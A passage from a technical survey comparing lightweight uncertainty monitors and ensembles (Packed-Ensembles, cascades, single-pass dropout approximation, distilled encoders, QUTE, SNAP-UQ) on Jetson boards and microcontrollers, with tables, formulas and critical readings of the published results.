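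|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adiac | 76.3 / 5.8 / 34.4 | 73.3 / 12.0 / 47.5 | 75.8 / 9.9 / 36.4 | 78.3 / 6.7 / 41.3 |
| CricketY | 87.3 / 4.2 / 83.1 | 85.8 / 7.7 / 69.7 | 87.0 / 9.3 / 77.5 | 85.2 / 3.8 / 80.2 |
| CricketZ | 88.2 / 3.6 / 56.5 | 87.2 / 9.2 / 49.6 | 88.6 / 10.6 / 49.5 | 87.3 / 8.0 / 54.2 |
| InlineSkate | 40.4 / 5.0 / 83.4 | 41.8 / 6.9 / 84.7 | 43.0 / 7.6 / 79.2 | 40.3 / 4.7 / 87.0 |
| Lightning7 | 86.9 / 20.8 / 87.4 | 84.7 / 18.7 / 97.8 | 85.3 / 23.6 / 80.9 | 85.8 / 14.6 / 92.4 |
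| Operations | 1 | 4 | 1.01 | 4 |

The operation counts match the formulas. BatchEnsemble needs as many operations as the full ensemble, while Packed-Ensembles need about as many as a single network.

Packed-Ensembles used a quarter of the full ensemble's arithmetic and had a lower false-positive rate on all five datasets and higher accuracy on three. However, the full ensemble was a weak baseline, since its false-positive rate was worse than the single network's on three of the five datasets. The false-positive rates were high for every method. On Lightning7, a monitor with 95% recall would raise a false alarm on at least 80% of the inputs that should not trigger one.

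Packed-Ensembles were clearly worse calibrated, with higher calibration error than both the full ensemble and the single network on every dataset in the table. Temperature scaling might correct some of this, and poor calibration would matter less for a fallback that only needs a good ranking of predictions by confidence.

On images, the full ensemble did better. The next table covers a large image classifier on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and a network that labels every pixel of synthetic driving scenes. "Answers kept" is the share of answers a monitor can accept while holding the error rate among them to 5%. All figures are in per cent.

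| Task and measure | Single network | BatchEnsemble | Packed-Ensembles | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 80.7 | – | 79.2 | 82.2 |
| ImageNet, answers kept | 64.2 | – | 62.0 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet, AUROC on very unfamiliar images | 90.8 | – | 89.8 | 92.1 |
| Driving, labelling quality | 71.6 | 64.9 | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Driving, AUROC on unfamiliar objects | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.6 | 84.0 |
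| Driving, false-positive rate | 57.2 | 48.0 | 53.0 | 51.4 |

On ImageNet, Packed-Ensembles did worse than a single network on all three measures. On the driving scenes, they did slightly better than a single network but worse than the full ensemble. BatchEnsemble had the lowest false-positive rate there, but it labelled pixels much less accurately than the single network, so an engineer would be unlikely to choose it just for better monitoring.

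Lafage and colleagues suspect that the packed members were too small for the driving scenes and suggest α = 3. Their regression tests with five members support this, since α = 4 gave better uncertainty estimates than α = 3 on both datasets, though still worse than the full ensemble's. According to the formula, α = 4 also needs 3.2 times the resources of one network.

The benchmark counts operations and does not measure running time. It also leaves out Tiny-Deep Ensemble.

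### Running extra members only on doubtful inputs

A cascade keeps the members at full size but runs them one at a time, running the next only if the result so far is doubtful.

The usual rule stops the cascade when the first member is confident. This improves accuracy efficiently, but it wastes time if the goal is to decide which answers to reject. An input with extremely low confidence will probably be rejected whatever the second member adds. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore run the second member only on inputs close to the boundary between acceptance and rejection:

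1. Use validation images to find the threshold τ at which the first member meets the target, such as accepting 80% of images.
2. Define a window around τ that contains the 10% of images with scores just below it and the 10% just above.
3. In use, run the first member, and accept or reject the answer immediately if its score lies outside the window.
4. If the score lies inside the window, run the second member and average their outputs.
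5. Compare the final score with a new threshold, fitted to the scores of the whole cascade.

With two members, about 20% of ordinary images go to the second, so an image takes on average 1.2 times as much computation as with a single network. The table shows results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet. The time is for one image on a server processor.

| Method | Answers kept at 5% error | Operations (billions) | Time per image | Images per second on a GPU |
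|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.2% | 4.09 | 39.7 ms | 826 |
| Cascade, 2 members | 57.0% | 4.91 | 50.6 ms | 687 |
| Full ensemble, 2 members | 57.5% | 8.18 | 84.2 ms | 439 |
| Packed-Ensembles, 4 members, α = 3 | 53.7% | 9.29 | 67.6 ms | 335 |

The cascade achieved 85% of the full ensemble's improvement while using 20% more operations and about 27% more time than a single network. In another comparison, a cascade of two small networks accepted about as many answers as one larger network from the same family, using less than 30% of the operations.

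Packed-Ensembles again did no better than a single network at keeping answers, although they needed 2.3 times as many operations. Xia and Bouganis suggest that ResNet-50 has little spare capacity on a task as hard as ImageNet, so dividing it into smaller members hurts more than it would on a small dataset. Lafage and colleagues' ImageNet results, from a different kind of network, are consistent with this.

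A cascade works well only near its chosen threshold. If the engineer later wants to reject more answers, they have to move the window too, because scores outside it come from a single network. AUROC covers all thresholds, so engineers can't use it to judge a cascade with one fixed window.

A cascade does not reduce storage. On the hypothetical microcontroller, a cascade of two members would just fit, at 200 KB of flash, but five members would need 500 KB, which is too much. A cascade of Tiny-Deep Ensemble members could in principle save both storage and average time, if the members differed enough to be worth running.

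The average computation per input can also rise after deployment. In tests where half the images were out-of-distribution, more images fell in the window, and the cascade slowed down in some cases. Xia and Bouganis restored its speed by using recent inputs, without labels, to recompute the window so that it again contained 20% of inputs. This limits the extra computation, but it also keeps some inputs from reaching another model just because many others are equally uncertain.

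### A small network on the device and a large one elsewhere

The second network can run remotely. *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a system with a small local network and a large remote one. A runtime monitor on the device, called the first supervisor, assesses whether the local answer is reliable enough to use. If the answer is not, the device sends the input to the remote network. The second supervisor then checks the remote answer and can trigger a fallback if that answer also appears unreliable.

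The first supervisor runs on every input, so it has to use little computation. For classifiers, *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks* recommends softmax confidence. For networks without softmax outputs, it recommends a score based on how far the activations lie from those seen in training. Both add very little.

This design needs less storage on the device than an ensemble because the large network runs remotely. It also works with a black-box classifier that returns probabilities, but it depends on a connection. If the local network takes 20 ms and a remote answer takes another 200 ms, sending a quarter of the inputs to the remote network gives an average of 70 ms per input. A doubtful input still takes 220 ms, and it gets no remote answer if the connection fails.

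### Average time and the deadline

In the ResNet-50 measurements, an image that needs only one member takes about 39.7 ms, and one that needs both takes about 84.2 ms. If a share q of the images needs both,

average time = 39.7 + 44.5q

For q = 0.2, this gives 48.6 ms, close to the measured 50.6 ms. Suppose a camera delivers an image every 60 ms and the system must finish each one before the next arrives. The average time is within the limit, but one image in five takes about 24 ms too long. If fog or darkness raises q above about 0.46, even the average exceeds the limit.

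Doubtful images also tend to come in runs, because bad weather or a confusing stretch of road lasts for many frames. If the program processes every image in turn, each slow one puts it another 24 ms behind. After ten in a row, it is almost a quarter of a second late, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels more than three metres in that time.

An attacker who can influence the input could cause such delays deliberately, by crafting it so that the network's confidence falls in the range that triggers extra computation. According to *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks* (2024), poor uncertainty estimates make networks that can stop early vulnerable to these slowdown attacks. The final answer may still be correct, so a test that measures only accuracy would not reveal the problem.

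An engineer with a hard deadline can reserve enough time for the slow path on every image, which in this example means allowing at least 84.2 ms or buying a faster processor. The cascade still saves energy, but it needs as fast a processor as the full ensemble.

Alternatively, the program can stop at the deadline and treat the unfinished image as rejected. The first member would have accepted half of the images in the window, so this could send up to 10% more of the ordinary images to the fallback. An attacker could also trigger the fallback at will, which might mean repeated emergency stops. Packed-Ensembles avoid this problem because they do the same amount of work for every input, but on ImageNet they lost the improvement that made an ensemble worth running.

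## Two lighter monitors measured on Jetson boards

Researchers have run two designs on NVIDIA's Jetson boards that, like Packed-Ensembles, do the same amount of work for every input. One is a white-box method that approximates Monte Carlo dropout in a single pass. The other is a data-box monitor, a separate network that checks whether a camera image resembles the training images.

Full ensembles use a lot of resources on boards like these. *UfM* (2026) used a Jetson Orin AGX, a newer and more powerful board than the two discussed below, to measure networks that estimate distances. In a ten-member ensemble, estimating the uncertainty took about 90% of the total latency, energy and memory. This is the expected share if ten members need ten times the resources of one, so the GPU's spare capacity saved almost nothing.

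### A mean and a variance instead of repeated passes

*The Benefit of the Doubt* (2021), by Lorena Qendro and colleagues, calculates the spread of Monte Carlo dropout's outputs in a single pass instead of by sampling. It represents each activation by a mean μ and a variance σ², and each layer computes new means and variances from the ones it receives. An earlier method, ApDeepSense, did this only for fully connected layers. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020) had also replaced dropout sampling with a single pass.

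Take a unit that computes y = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Dropout keeps each input xᵢ with probability q and otherwise sets it to zero. Let zᵢ be 1 if it keeps the input and 0 if not. Then

E[zᵢxᵢ] = qμᵢ
E[(zᵢxᵢ)²] = q(μᵢ² + σᵢ²)

The variance of zᵢxᵢ is the second line minus the square of the first. Multiplying by a weight wᵢ multiplies the variance by wᵢ², and the variances of independent terms add up, so

mean of y = q Σ wᵢμᵢ + b
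variance of y = Σ wᵢ² [q(μᵢ² + σᵢ²) − q²μᵢ²]

Suppose a unit has two inputs, 2 and 3, with weights 3 and −1, no bias, and q = 0.5. If the inputs are known exactly, their variances are zero and the formulas give

mean = 0.5 × (6 − 3) = 1.5
variance = 9 × (2 − 1) + 1 × (4.5 − 2.25) = 11.25

Dropout has four equally likely outcomes here: 3 with both inputs on, 6 or −3 with one on, and 0 with neither. Their mean is 1.5 and their variance is 11.25, so the calculation is exact. If the second input came from an earlier dropout layer and had a variance of 1, the output variance would rise by 0.5, to 11.75.

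Many software libraries divide the kept inputs by q so that dropout leaves the mean unchanged. With this scaling, *Favour* (2023) gives each input a variance of σ² + (μ² + σ²)(1 − q)/q after dropout. The output variance in the example would then be 45 instead of 11.25, so the engineer has to use the formula that matches the training software.

### Convolutions and ReLU units

A convolution computes the same kind of weighted sum for each small patch of an image. The program therefore runs two convolutions per layer, one on the means with the ordinary weights and one on the variances with the squared weights.

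The formulas are exact only if the inputs vary independently. Inputs to layers after the first usually don't, because neighbouring patches overlap and many units read the same inputs. Suppose two units compute the y of the example, and the next layer subtracts one from the other without further dropout. The result is always zero, so its true variance is zero, but the formula adds the two variances and gives 22.5. If the next layer adds the units instead, the true variance is 45, but the formula still gives 22.5.

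*Favour* describes the exact update for a layer with fixed weights, WΣWᵀ, where Σ holds the covariance of every pair of inputs. For 256 activations, Σ has 65,536 entries, compared with 256 if only the variances are kept. Brach, Sick and Dürr (2023), in *Single-shot Bayesian approximation for neural networks*, also leave out the covariances, arguing that dropout makes them small in deeper layers.

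A ReLU unit needs a second approximation. Its output depends on how often its input is negative, which the mean and variance alone do not determine. The method assumes that the input follows a normal distribution. With Φ for the share of a standard normal curve below μ/σ, and φ for the height of the curve at that point,

mean after ReLU = μΦ + σφ
variance after ReLU = (μ² + σ²)Φ + μσφ − (mean after ReLU)²

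For the example, with μ = 1.5 and σ² = 11.25, the approximation gives a mean of 2.22 and a variance of 5.97. The four real outcomes become 3, 6, 0 and 0, which have a mean of 2.25 and a variance of 6.19. The approximation is surprisingly good for a distribution with only four values.

The output of a ReLU unit is not normally distributed, since many of its values are exactly zero. The calculation for the next layer still approximates it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) calls this step moment matching and uses it, with the same independence assumption, for networks whose weights are also uncertain.

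Qendro's method draws random logits from the normal distributions at the output, applies softmax to each draw and averages the probabilities. This sampling repeats only the last step, which takes very little computation.

### How close is it to real dropout?

Brach and colleagues compared the two on a network trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The entropy from one calculated pass correlated with the entropy from 50 dropout passes at 0.98 on those five classes and 0.97 on the other five. The ordinary network's entropy correlated with the dropout entropy at 0.93 and 0.89.

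The single calculated pass separated familiar from unfamiliar classes by entropy about as well as 20 dropout passes, and slightly worse than 30. Five networks that each used the calculated pass did better than one, so an engineer could use some of the saved time to run a small ensemble.

In Brach and colleagues' regression tests, replacing 10,000 dropout passes with the method made the program about 50 to 630 times faster. They write that the speedup roughly equals the number of dropout passes, but the measured speedup is smaller, presumably because software can process many passes together.

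Qendro and colleagues tested their version on small classifiers for motion and speech. Qendro (2022), in *Efficient, robust and uncertainty aware mobile health*, describes the experiments in more detail. The base model has four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Two datasets contain motion-sensor readings, and the third contains one-second recordings of ten spoken commands. The researchers added disturbances such as rotated sensors and background noise.

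Each cell gives accuracy and negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Calculated variance | Dropout, 30 passes | Ensemble, 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHAR, six activities | 0.92 / 42.14 | 0.95 / 2.56 | 0.93 / 4.13 | 0.93 / 4.36 |
| Opportunity, four activities | 0.84 / 12.35 | 0.87 / 2.39 | 0.85 / 2.28 | 0.84 / 3.60 |
| Speech Commands, ten words | 0.78 / 2.11 | 0.82 / 1.01 | 0.81 / 1.08 | 0.81 / 1.08 |

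The calculated variance did best on every dataset except Opportunity, where 30 dropout passes had a slightly lower negative log-likelihood. On Speech Commands, its lead over dropout was tiny, since one percentage point of accuracy is only about six of the 562 test recordings.

Qendro's method approximates dropout, so its large advantage over dropout on HHAR is odd. One possible reason is that the method also gives the first layer a standard deviation computed from the training data, as if every sensor reading were uncertain by that amount. The dropout baseline has no such input uncertainty, so the comparison tests this addition as well as the faster approximation.

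The likelihood figures are also hard to interpret. A network that gave all six HHAR activities the same probability would normally score ln 6, or 1.79, which is better than any method in the table. On Opportunity, the uniform score would be 1.39, again better than any method. Qendro may have scaled the figures differently, so it is safer to compare methods within a row than to rely on the size of the gaps.

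For a fallback, it is more useful to know whether uncertain answers are more often wrong. Qendro plots entropy separately for right and wrong answers and judges the method better than the ten-member ensemble on all three datasets. She judges it better than 30 dropout passes on HHAR and similar on the other two. She gives no AUROC to show how large these differences are.

### Energy and memory on the TX2 and the Nano

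The researchers ran the classifiers on a Jetson TX2 and on the smaller Jetson Nano, both with and without the Nano's GPU. They read the power from a monitoring chip and averaged ten runs over the whole test set. The times exclude loading the model, and this omission favours ensembles on any board that cannot keep all the members in memory at once.

*The Benefit of the Doubt* reports energy savings of up to 28 times with little extra memory, and Qendro describes the added computation over an ordinary pass as slight. The 28-fold saving is almost certainly relative to 30 dropout passes, because a ten-member ensemble uses only about ten times the energy of one network. If so, the calculated pass took about 7% more energy than an ordinary one.

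That is much less than expected. Two convolutions per layer should roughly double the work of a single pass, which is about one-fifteenth the work of 30 passes. The base model has only five layers, so the fixed overhead of starting each run may use more energy than the convolutions. For a larger network or a chip with one core, it is safer to plan for double the time.

On the hypothetical microcontroller from earlier, the calculated pass would take about 100 ms, compared with 500 ms for ten dropout passes. Storing a variance with every activation would raise working memory from 30 KB to about 60 KB, just within the 64 KB of RAM. The weights would still take 100 KB if the program squared them as needed, or 200 KB if it also stored the squares.

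The method works on an existing network without retraining, provided the network was trained with dropout. But every layer has to handle means and variances, so the engineer needs the weights and has to replace the ordinary layer operations. Some layers need extra formulas. For max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, Brach and colleagues compare two normal distributions at a time, so a 2 × 2 patch takes three comparisons.

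### A small encoder that copies a large one

SelfOracle uses an autoencoder to rebuild each camera image. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, need only the encoder, the first half of such a network. It describes an image with 30 latent variables, each with a mean and a variance. Training encourages one variable to respond mainly to rain and another mainly to the background, a property called disentanglement.

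The monitor clusters the training images by their values of these two variables. It raises a rain alarm if a new image is unlikely to belong to any rain cluster, and it checks the background the same way. The car can choose a fallback based on the reason for the alarm.

To shrink the encoder, the researchers used distillation, which trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student has the same layout with a fixed share of the neurons removed from each layer. (Distillation can also train extra outputs on the base model, but this student remains a separate network.) For each latent variable, the training compares the teacher's normal distribution T with the student's distribution S:

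loss = ½ [KL(T‖S) + KL(S‖T)]
KL(T‖S) = ln(σ_S/σ_T) + (σ_T² + (μ_T − μ_S)²) / (2σ_S²) − ½

The loss is zero if the means and variances match. With variances of 1 and means that differ by 2, it is 2.

A student could match most of the latent variables and still mix up rain and background. To discourage this, training adds two constraints, using pairs of images that differ only in rain or only in background. The first requires the student's rain variable to match the teacher's equally well before and after a change in the rain. The second is meant to keep that change from affecting the other variables. The penalty for breaking a constraint grows until the violation falls within a set margin.

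### What the guarantee covers

Rahiminasab and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the student's average loss on new images can exceed its loss on the training images. The bound uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of networks can fit random patterns. The bound applies to the distillation loss and, separately, to the two constraints.

The guarantee does not cover detection, because it assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the training images, and the monitor is supposed to recognise images from outside that distribution. A student could also match its teacher closely on familiar images but give quite different outputs in heavy rain.

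Even for the training loss, the bound is far too loose to be useful. Its largest term contains the factor

(1 + ν + Δ/L)^L

where 1 + ν limits the size of the initial weights, Δ limits how far training moves them, and L is the number of layers. With the published values of 4,899, 15,920 and 7, this factor alone is about 10²⁷, and the whole bound comes to about 10³⁷. The researchers rescale the distillation loss so that it cannot exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. They show that the complexity term falls as the number of training images grows, but at 3,000 images it is still astronomically large.

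The evidence that the student works therefore comes from the tests. The training images come from the CARLA driving simulator and show rural roads and highways in light or moderate rain. Heavy rain and dry weather count as unfamiliar for the rain monitor, as do urban roads for the background monitor. The student in the table has half the neurons removed from each layer.

| Encoder | AUROC, rain | AUROC, background | Memory | Average time on the Jetson Nano |
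|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 97% | 88% | 12.4 MB | 131.83 ms |
| Student | about 86% | about 80% | 4.37 MB | 54.33 ms |

The student uses about 65% less memory and 59% less time. However, the probability of ranking a random unfamiliar image below a random familiar one rises from 3% to about 14% for rain, and from 12% to about 20% for the background, so Rahiminasab and colleagues overstate the result when they describe its performance as preserved.

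The researchers measured the times on the Nano's four CPU cores, because the base model may need the GPU. If a camera delivers ten images a second, the student is fast enough on average, but the teacher is too slow. The researchers stress hard deadlines but report only average times. Their memory figure covers only the model's parameters, not the activations or the surrounding software.

### What each monitor saves and misses

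These results don't show which design is better, because the two studies tested different things. Qendro's base model classifies motion and sound. She measures how well uncertainty matches a network's answers, and compares her method with dropout and ensembles. Rahiminasab and colleagues use an encoder that processes camera images. They measure how well a monitor recognises new weather and roads, and compare the student only with its teacher.

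Calculating the variance avoids repeated passes, but its running time grows with the base model, while the student encoder's running time is the same whatever model it monitors. If a base model took 20 ms on the Nano's processor and the calculation doubled that, the added 20 ms would be less than the encoder's 54 ms. If the base model took 200 ms, the calculation would add 200 ms, and the encoder would be much faster.

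Calculating the variance gives the same uncertainty faster, so it would probably do little to reduce the many false alarms that dropout raised in the driving study by Grewal and colleagues.

The encoder can miss errors on familiar roads in familiar rain, and its two alarms may not respond to other changes, such as a dirty lens. It can also raise needless alarms on dry roads, which count as unfamiliar because all the training images had rain, even though they would be easier for most driving networks. Rahiminasab and colleagues did not pair the encoder with a base model, so their AUROC does not measure how many wrong outputs it would catch. Like SelfOracle, the encoder cannot directly detect a fault in the base model.

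## Monitors that fit on a microcontroller

A Jetson Nano is a large computer compared with the chip in a battery-powered sensor. The distilled encoder tested on it has 4.37 MB of parameters. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) compares monitors on two microcontroller boards, the larger of which has less than half that much flash.

| | Larger board | Smaller board |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | 2 MB | 256 KB |
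| RAM | 512 KB | 64 KB |
| Clock | 216 MHz | 80 MHz |
| Typical power | 285 mW | 25 mW |

The smaller board, which QUTE was designed for, has the same memory as the hypothetical microcontroller from earlier. At typical power, it takes five times as long as the larger board to classify one CIFAR-10 photograph but uses less energy, about 7 millijoules compared with 17.

The three base models are small too. Two have four layers each, one to classify handwritten digits and one to recognize ten spoken commands. The third is ResNet-8, which classifies CIFAR-10 photographs.

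### Early exits as ensemble members

An early exit is an extra output placed partway through a network. Engineers often use exits to save time by stopping the network as soon as one gives a confident answer. In *Early Exit Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Qendro, Campbell and colleagues (2021) instead run the whole network and average the predictions of all the exits with the final one, so a single forward pass gives an ensemble of predictions.

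An exit after a few layers also behaves like a smaller network, and Ghanathe and Wilton found that smaller networks could be less overconfident on corrupted images. They trained four sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10. On corrupted images, all four had accuracies of only 20% to 27%, but the largest had a calibration error of 0.43, compared with 0.25 to 0.28 for the others. Fog lowered the average confidence of the smallest network by 30% and that of the largest by only 11%. But random noise lowered confidence by 7% in the smallest network and 13% in the largest, so an ensemble probably needs both shallow and deep predictions.

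Shallow exits classify poorly. When Ghanathe and Wilton added two plain exits to a small ResNet, the exits reached 60% and 71% accuracy, compared with 84% at the end of the network. Early-exit ensembles make up for this with extra fully connected layers at each exit. On CIFAR-10, these layers had 397,000 weights, which at one byte each would not fit in the smaller board's flash even without the base model.

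Exits also need working memory. Early layers produce large feature maps, the grids of activations that later layers process, and the program may have to keep a map in memory for an exit instead of overwriting it. The early-exit ensemble had the highest peak RAM use of the methods Ghanathe and Wilton ran on the boards.

Leaving out the fully connected layers would save most of the storage, but it lowered the ensemble's F1 on CIFAR-10 from 0.85 to 0.78. (F1 combines precision and recall, and on these datasets it is close to accuracy.)

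### How QUTE trains with exits and then removes them

QUTE puts all its ensemble members at the end of the network, where the features are best. Several output heads that receive the same features and learn from the same labels could easily end up making the same predictions. QUTE makes them differ by giving each head weights from a different early exit:

1. Attach K small heads to the end of the base model. Each has one light convolutional layer, followed by a classifier.
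2. Attach K early exits at evenly spaced depths, each with a convolutional layer of the same shape.
3. Before every training batch, copy the weights of each exit's convolutional layer into the matching head.
4. Train the base model, exits and heads together on the batch. The next copy overwrites what the head's convolutional layer has just learned, but the head's classifier keeps its changes and so adapts to the exit's weights.
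5. For the last 10% of the training, freeze the base model and continue with the exits and heads.
6. Remove the exits and the original output, which was overconfident. In use, average the probabilities from the K heads, as in a deep ensemble.

The training loss adds up the errors of all the outputs:

L = L_final + Σₖ τₖ L_exit,k + Σₖ wₖ L_head,k

The weight wₖ is 3 for the first head and increases by 0.5 for each head after that, so the heads influence the shared layers to different degrees.

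With K = 2, the heads added about 8,200 weights on CIFAR-10, 2% of what the early-exit ensemble added. The copying seems to matter, because accuracy-drop detection got about 15% worse on average without it.

QUTE is a white-box method because the base model has to train together with the heads. Its ensemble can have only as many members as the network has places for exits.

### Time and program size on the boards

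In this table, each cell gives the program's size in KB and the time per input in milliseconds.

| Method | Speech, larger board | CIFAR-10, larger board | Speech, smaller board | CIFAR-10, smaller board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 295 / 22.7 | 344 / 58.0 | 85 / 161 | 188 / 291 |
| Deep ensemble, 2 members | 322 / 45.4 | 423 / 116.2 | 111 / 321 | does not fit |
| Early-exit ensemble | 362 / 51.7 | 736 / 65.4 | 158 / 376 | does not fit |
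| QUTE | 298 / 24.1 | 355 / 59.6 | 93 / 173 | 201 / 298 |

QUTE took 2% to 8% longer than the base model in these tests. The two ensemble members, which ran in sequence, took twice as long as one network.

The early-exit ensemble needs only one pass, but it was slower than two complete networks on speech. The gap was wider on digits, where the ensemble took 23.7 ms on the smaller board and the two networks took 9.3 ms. The extra layers at the exits evidently took longer to run than a second copy of such a small network.

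Ghanathe and Wilton (2025) presented QUTE at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and reported the same main savings as in the 2024 text. Latency was 31% lower on average (53% on speech and 9% on CIFAR-10), and models had 59% fewer parameters than the closest earlier method, the early-exit ensemble. Complete programs on the larger board were 18% smaller for speech and 52% smaller for CIFAR-10. Compared with the deep ensemble, QUTE cut latency by almost half, but program size by only 7% and 16%.

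The code that runs the layers takes up flash along with the weights, but ensemble members can share that code. For the digit network, the code took four times as much memory as the weights, so adding a second network raised the program's size on the smaller board only from 100 to 109 KB.

On the smaller board with CIFAR-10, the early-exit ensemble exceeded the available memory by 270 KB, but the deep ensemble exceeded it by only 1.9 KB, less than 1% of the flash. An engineer could probably save that much by trimming the code or slightly shrinking one member, though the deep ensemble would still take about 580 ms per image and leave no flash for anything else. Such small savings would not make room for five members, since each added network took about 79 KB on the larger board.

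Ghanathe and Wilton did not test Tiny-Deep Ensemble, which they describe as needing specialised hardware, although it has a sequential version. They also excluded Monte Carlo dropout from the board tests because they thought it depended on a special hardware module. Ordinary software can also run dropout, though slowly on a chip like this.

### Small gains over plain softmax

The next table gives AUROC for two tasks. The columns for errors show how well the monitor separates wrong answers from right ones on a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs. The columns for unfamiliar inputs show how well it separates correctly classified inputs from out-of-distribution ones, such as pictures of clothes shown to the digit network.

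| Monitor | Digits, errors | Digits, unfamiliar | Speech, errors | Speech, unfamiliar | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Dropout | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Early-exit ensemble | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
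| QUTE | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

For detecting errors on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence scored 0.84, while QUTE and the deep ensemble both scored 0.86. On speech, the difference was only 0.01. QUTE added little overhead on the smaller board (7 ms and 13 KB) and raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 83% to 85%, but it did little to improve the detection of individual errors.

QUTE's advantage was large only on digits. The softmax AUROC of 0.07 for pictures of clothes means the network was nearly always more confident about clothes than about digits it had classified correctly. Averaging the outputs of two such networks can still work much better if they confidently mistake a shoe for different digits, because the top probability then falls.

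The digit results may also depend on which trained network the researchers used. The base model had an F1 of 0.910 in the main comparison, but 0.937 with temperature scaling in a separate comparison, close to QUTE's 0.941. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so the two base-model figures must come from different training runs or test images. The scaled model's negative log-likelihood was also about as good as QUTE's, at 0.203 against 0.199.

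QUTE did better at the main task Ghanathe and Wilton intend it for, detecting when a device in the field has become less accurate, for example because its lens has fogged up. The monitor averages the confidence of the last 100 predictions and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. An alarm counts as correct if the accuracy over those 100 predictions is at least three standard deviations below its usual level. For a network that is normally 84% accurate, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 percentage points, so the accuracy would have to fall to about 73%.

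On corrupted digits, the area under the precision-recall curve for these alarms was 0.63 for QUTE and 0.54 for softmax confidence; on corrupted speech, it was 0.61 and 0.52. The early-exit ensemble matched QUTE on digits and reached 0.58 on speech. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, QUTE reached 0.78, compared with 0.61 for softmax confidence with temperature scaling. The smaller board takes 298 ms per image, so 100 predictions take about half a minute. The alarm can prompt someone to clean the lens, but it comes too late to block a particular wrong answer.

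QUTE's small heads worked less well on a larger network. When classifying photographs into 200 classes, QUTE had a negative log-likelihood of 3.70, compared with 2.53 for the early-exit ensemble. Adding another layer to each head improved this to 2.76 but slightly lowered F1.

### SNAP-UQ: predicting the next layer

A monitor can also detect unusual activity inside the network without adding output heads. *SNAP-UQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) monitors two layers, one near the middle of the base model and one near the end. For each, a small predictor estimates the layer's activations from those of the previous layer. If the real activations are far from the estimate, the input is probably unlike the training data.

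Let a be the activations of the chosen layer, d their number, and a′ the activations of the layer before. The monitor compresses a′ into a short list z of 32 to 128 numbers. From z, the predictor computes a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each activation aᵢ. The layer's surprise is

e = (1/d) Σᵢ ((aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

and the overall score S is a weighted average of the surprise at the two layers.

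Suppose a layer has two activations, and the predictor gives them means of 2 and 5 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. If the actual values are 3 and 5, the surprise is (4 + 0)/2 = 2. If the predicted means and standard deviations are accurate, the average surprise on familiar inputs is about 1.

The method works only if the predictor is accurate on familiar inputs but too simple to be accurate on others. The base model computes each layer exactly from the one before, so a perfect predictor would match it on every input, even in thick fog, and never signal a problem. The method can also miss a mistake by the base model when the input looks ordinary and its activations follow the usual pattern.

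Lamaakal and colleagues therefore usually combine S with the network's confidence. They define

m = α(1 − C) + (1 − α)(1 − G)
U = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁S + β₂m)))

where C is the highest softmax probability, G is its lead over the second-highest, and α lies between 0 and 1. U is the final uncertainty.

Training the predictors and running the monitor require no labels, but fitting the three β values requires a small labelled set that includes corrupted or out-of-distribution inputs. If β₂ is zero and β₁ is positive, the fit only converts S into a probability and doesn't change the ranking. If confidence is included, the fit also sets the relative weights of S and confidence, so the ranking depends on the labels.

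Lamaakal and colleagues estimate that the monitor adds a few tens of kilobytes of flash and less than 2% to the arithmetic. For each chosen layer, a predictor with r compressed inputs has about 2dr + 2d parameters. At one byte per parameter, that is about 8 KB per layer for d = 128 and r = 32, and 132 KB for d = 512 and r = 128, the top of the ranges they mention. Two predictors of the larger size would not fit in the flash of QUTE's smaller board.

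### SNAP-UQ's measurements are hard to interpret

Each cell gives flash in KB, peak RAM in KB and time in milliseconds.

| Task and board | Base model | Deep ensemble | Early-exit ensemble | SNAP-UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, larger | 220 / 84 / 60 | 290 / 108 / 70 | 360 / 132 / 85 | 182 / 70 / 52 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 280 / 128 / 95 | 680 / 176 / 125 | 540 / 190 / 110 | 292 / 120 / 83 |
| Speech, smaller | 140 / 60 / 170 | 210 / 86 / 200 | 320 / 104 / 240 | 118 / 51 / 113 |
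| CIFAR-10, smaller | 180 / 92 / 260 | does not fit | does not fit | 158 / 85 / 178 |

According to these figures, the base model runs faster with the monitor than without it. An extra computation cannot speed up a network, so the difference must come from how the researchers built the programs. According to a note in the paper, they compiled the SNAP-UQ version with 8-bit integers and merged operations. The figures therefore don't show the monitor's own overhead, and the way the programs were built may also explain much of SNAP-UQ's advantage over the ensembles.

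The deep ensemble's times are also strange. On speech, it takes 70 ms on the larger board, only 17% longer than one network, whereas Ghanathe and Wilton found that two members took twice as long.

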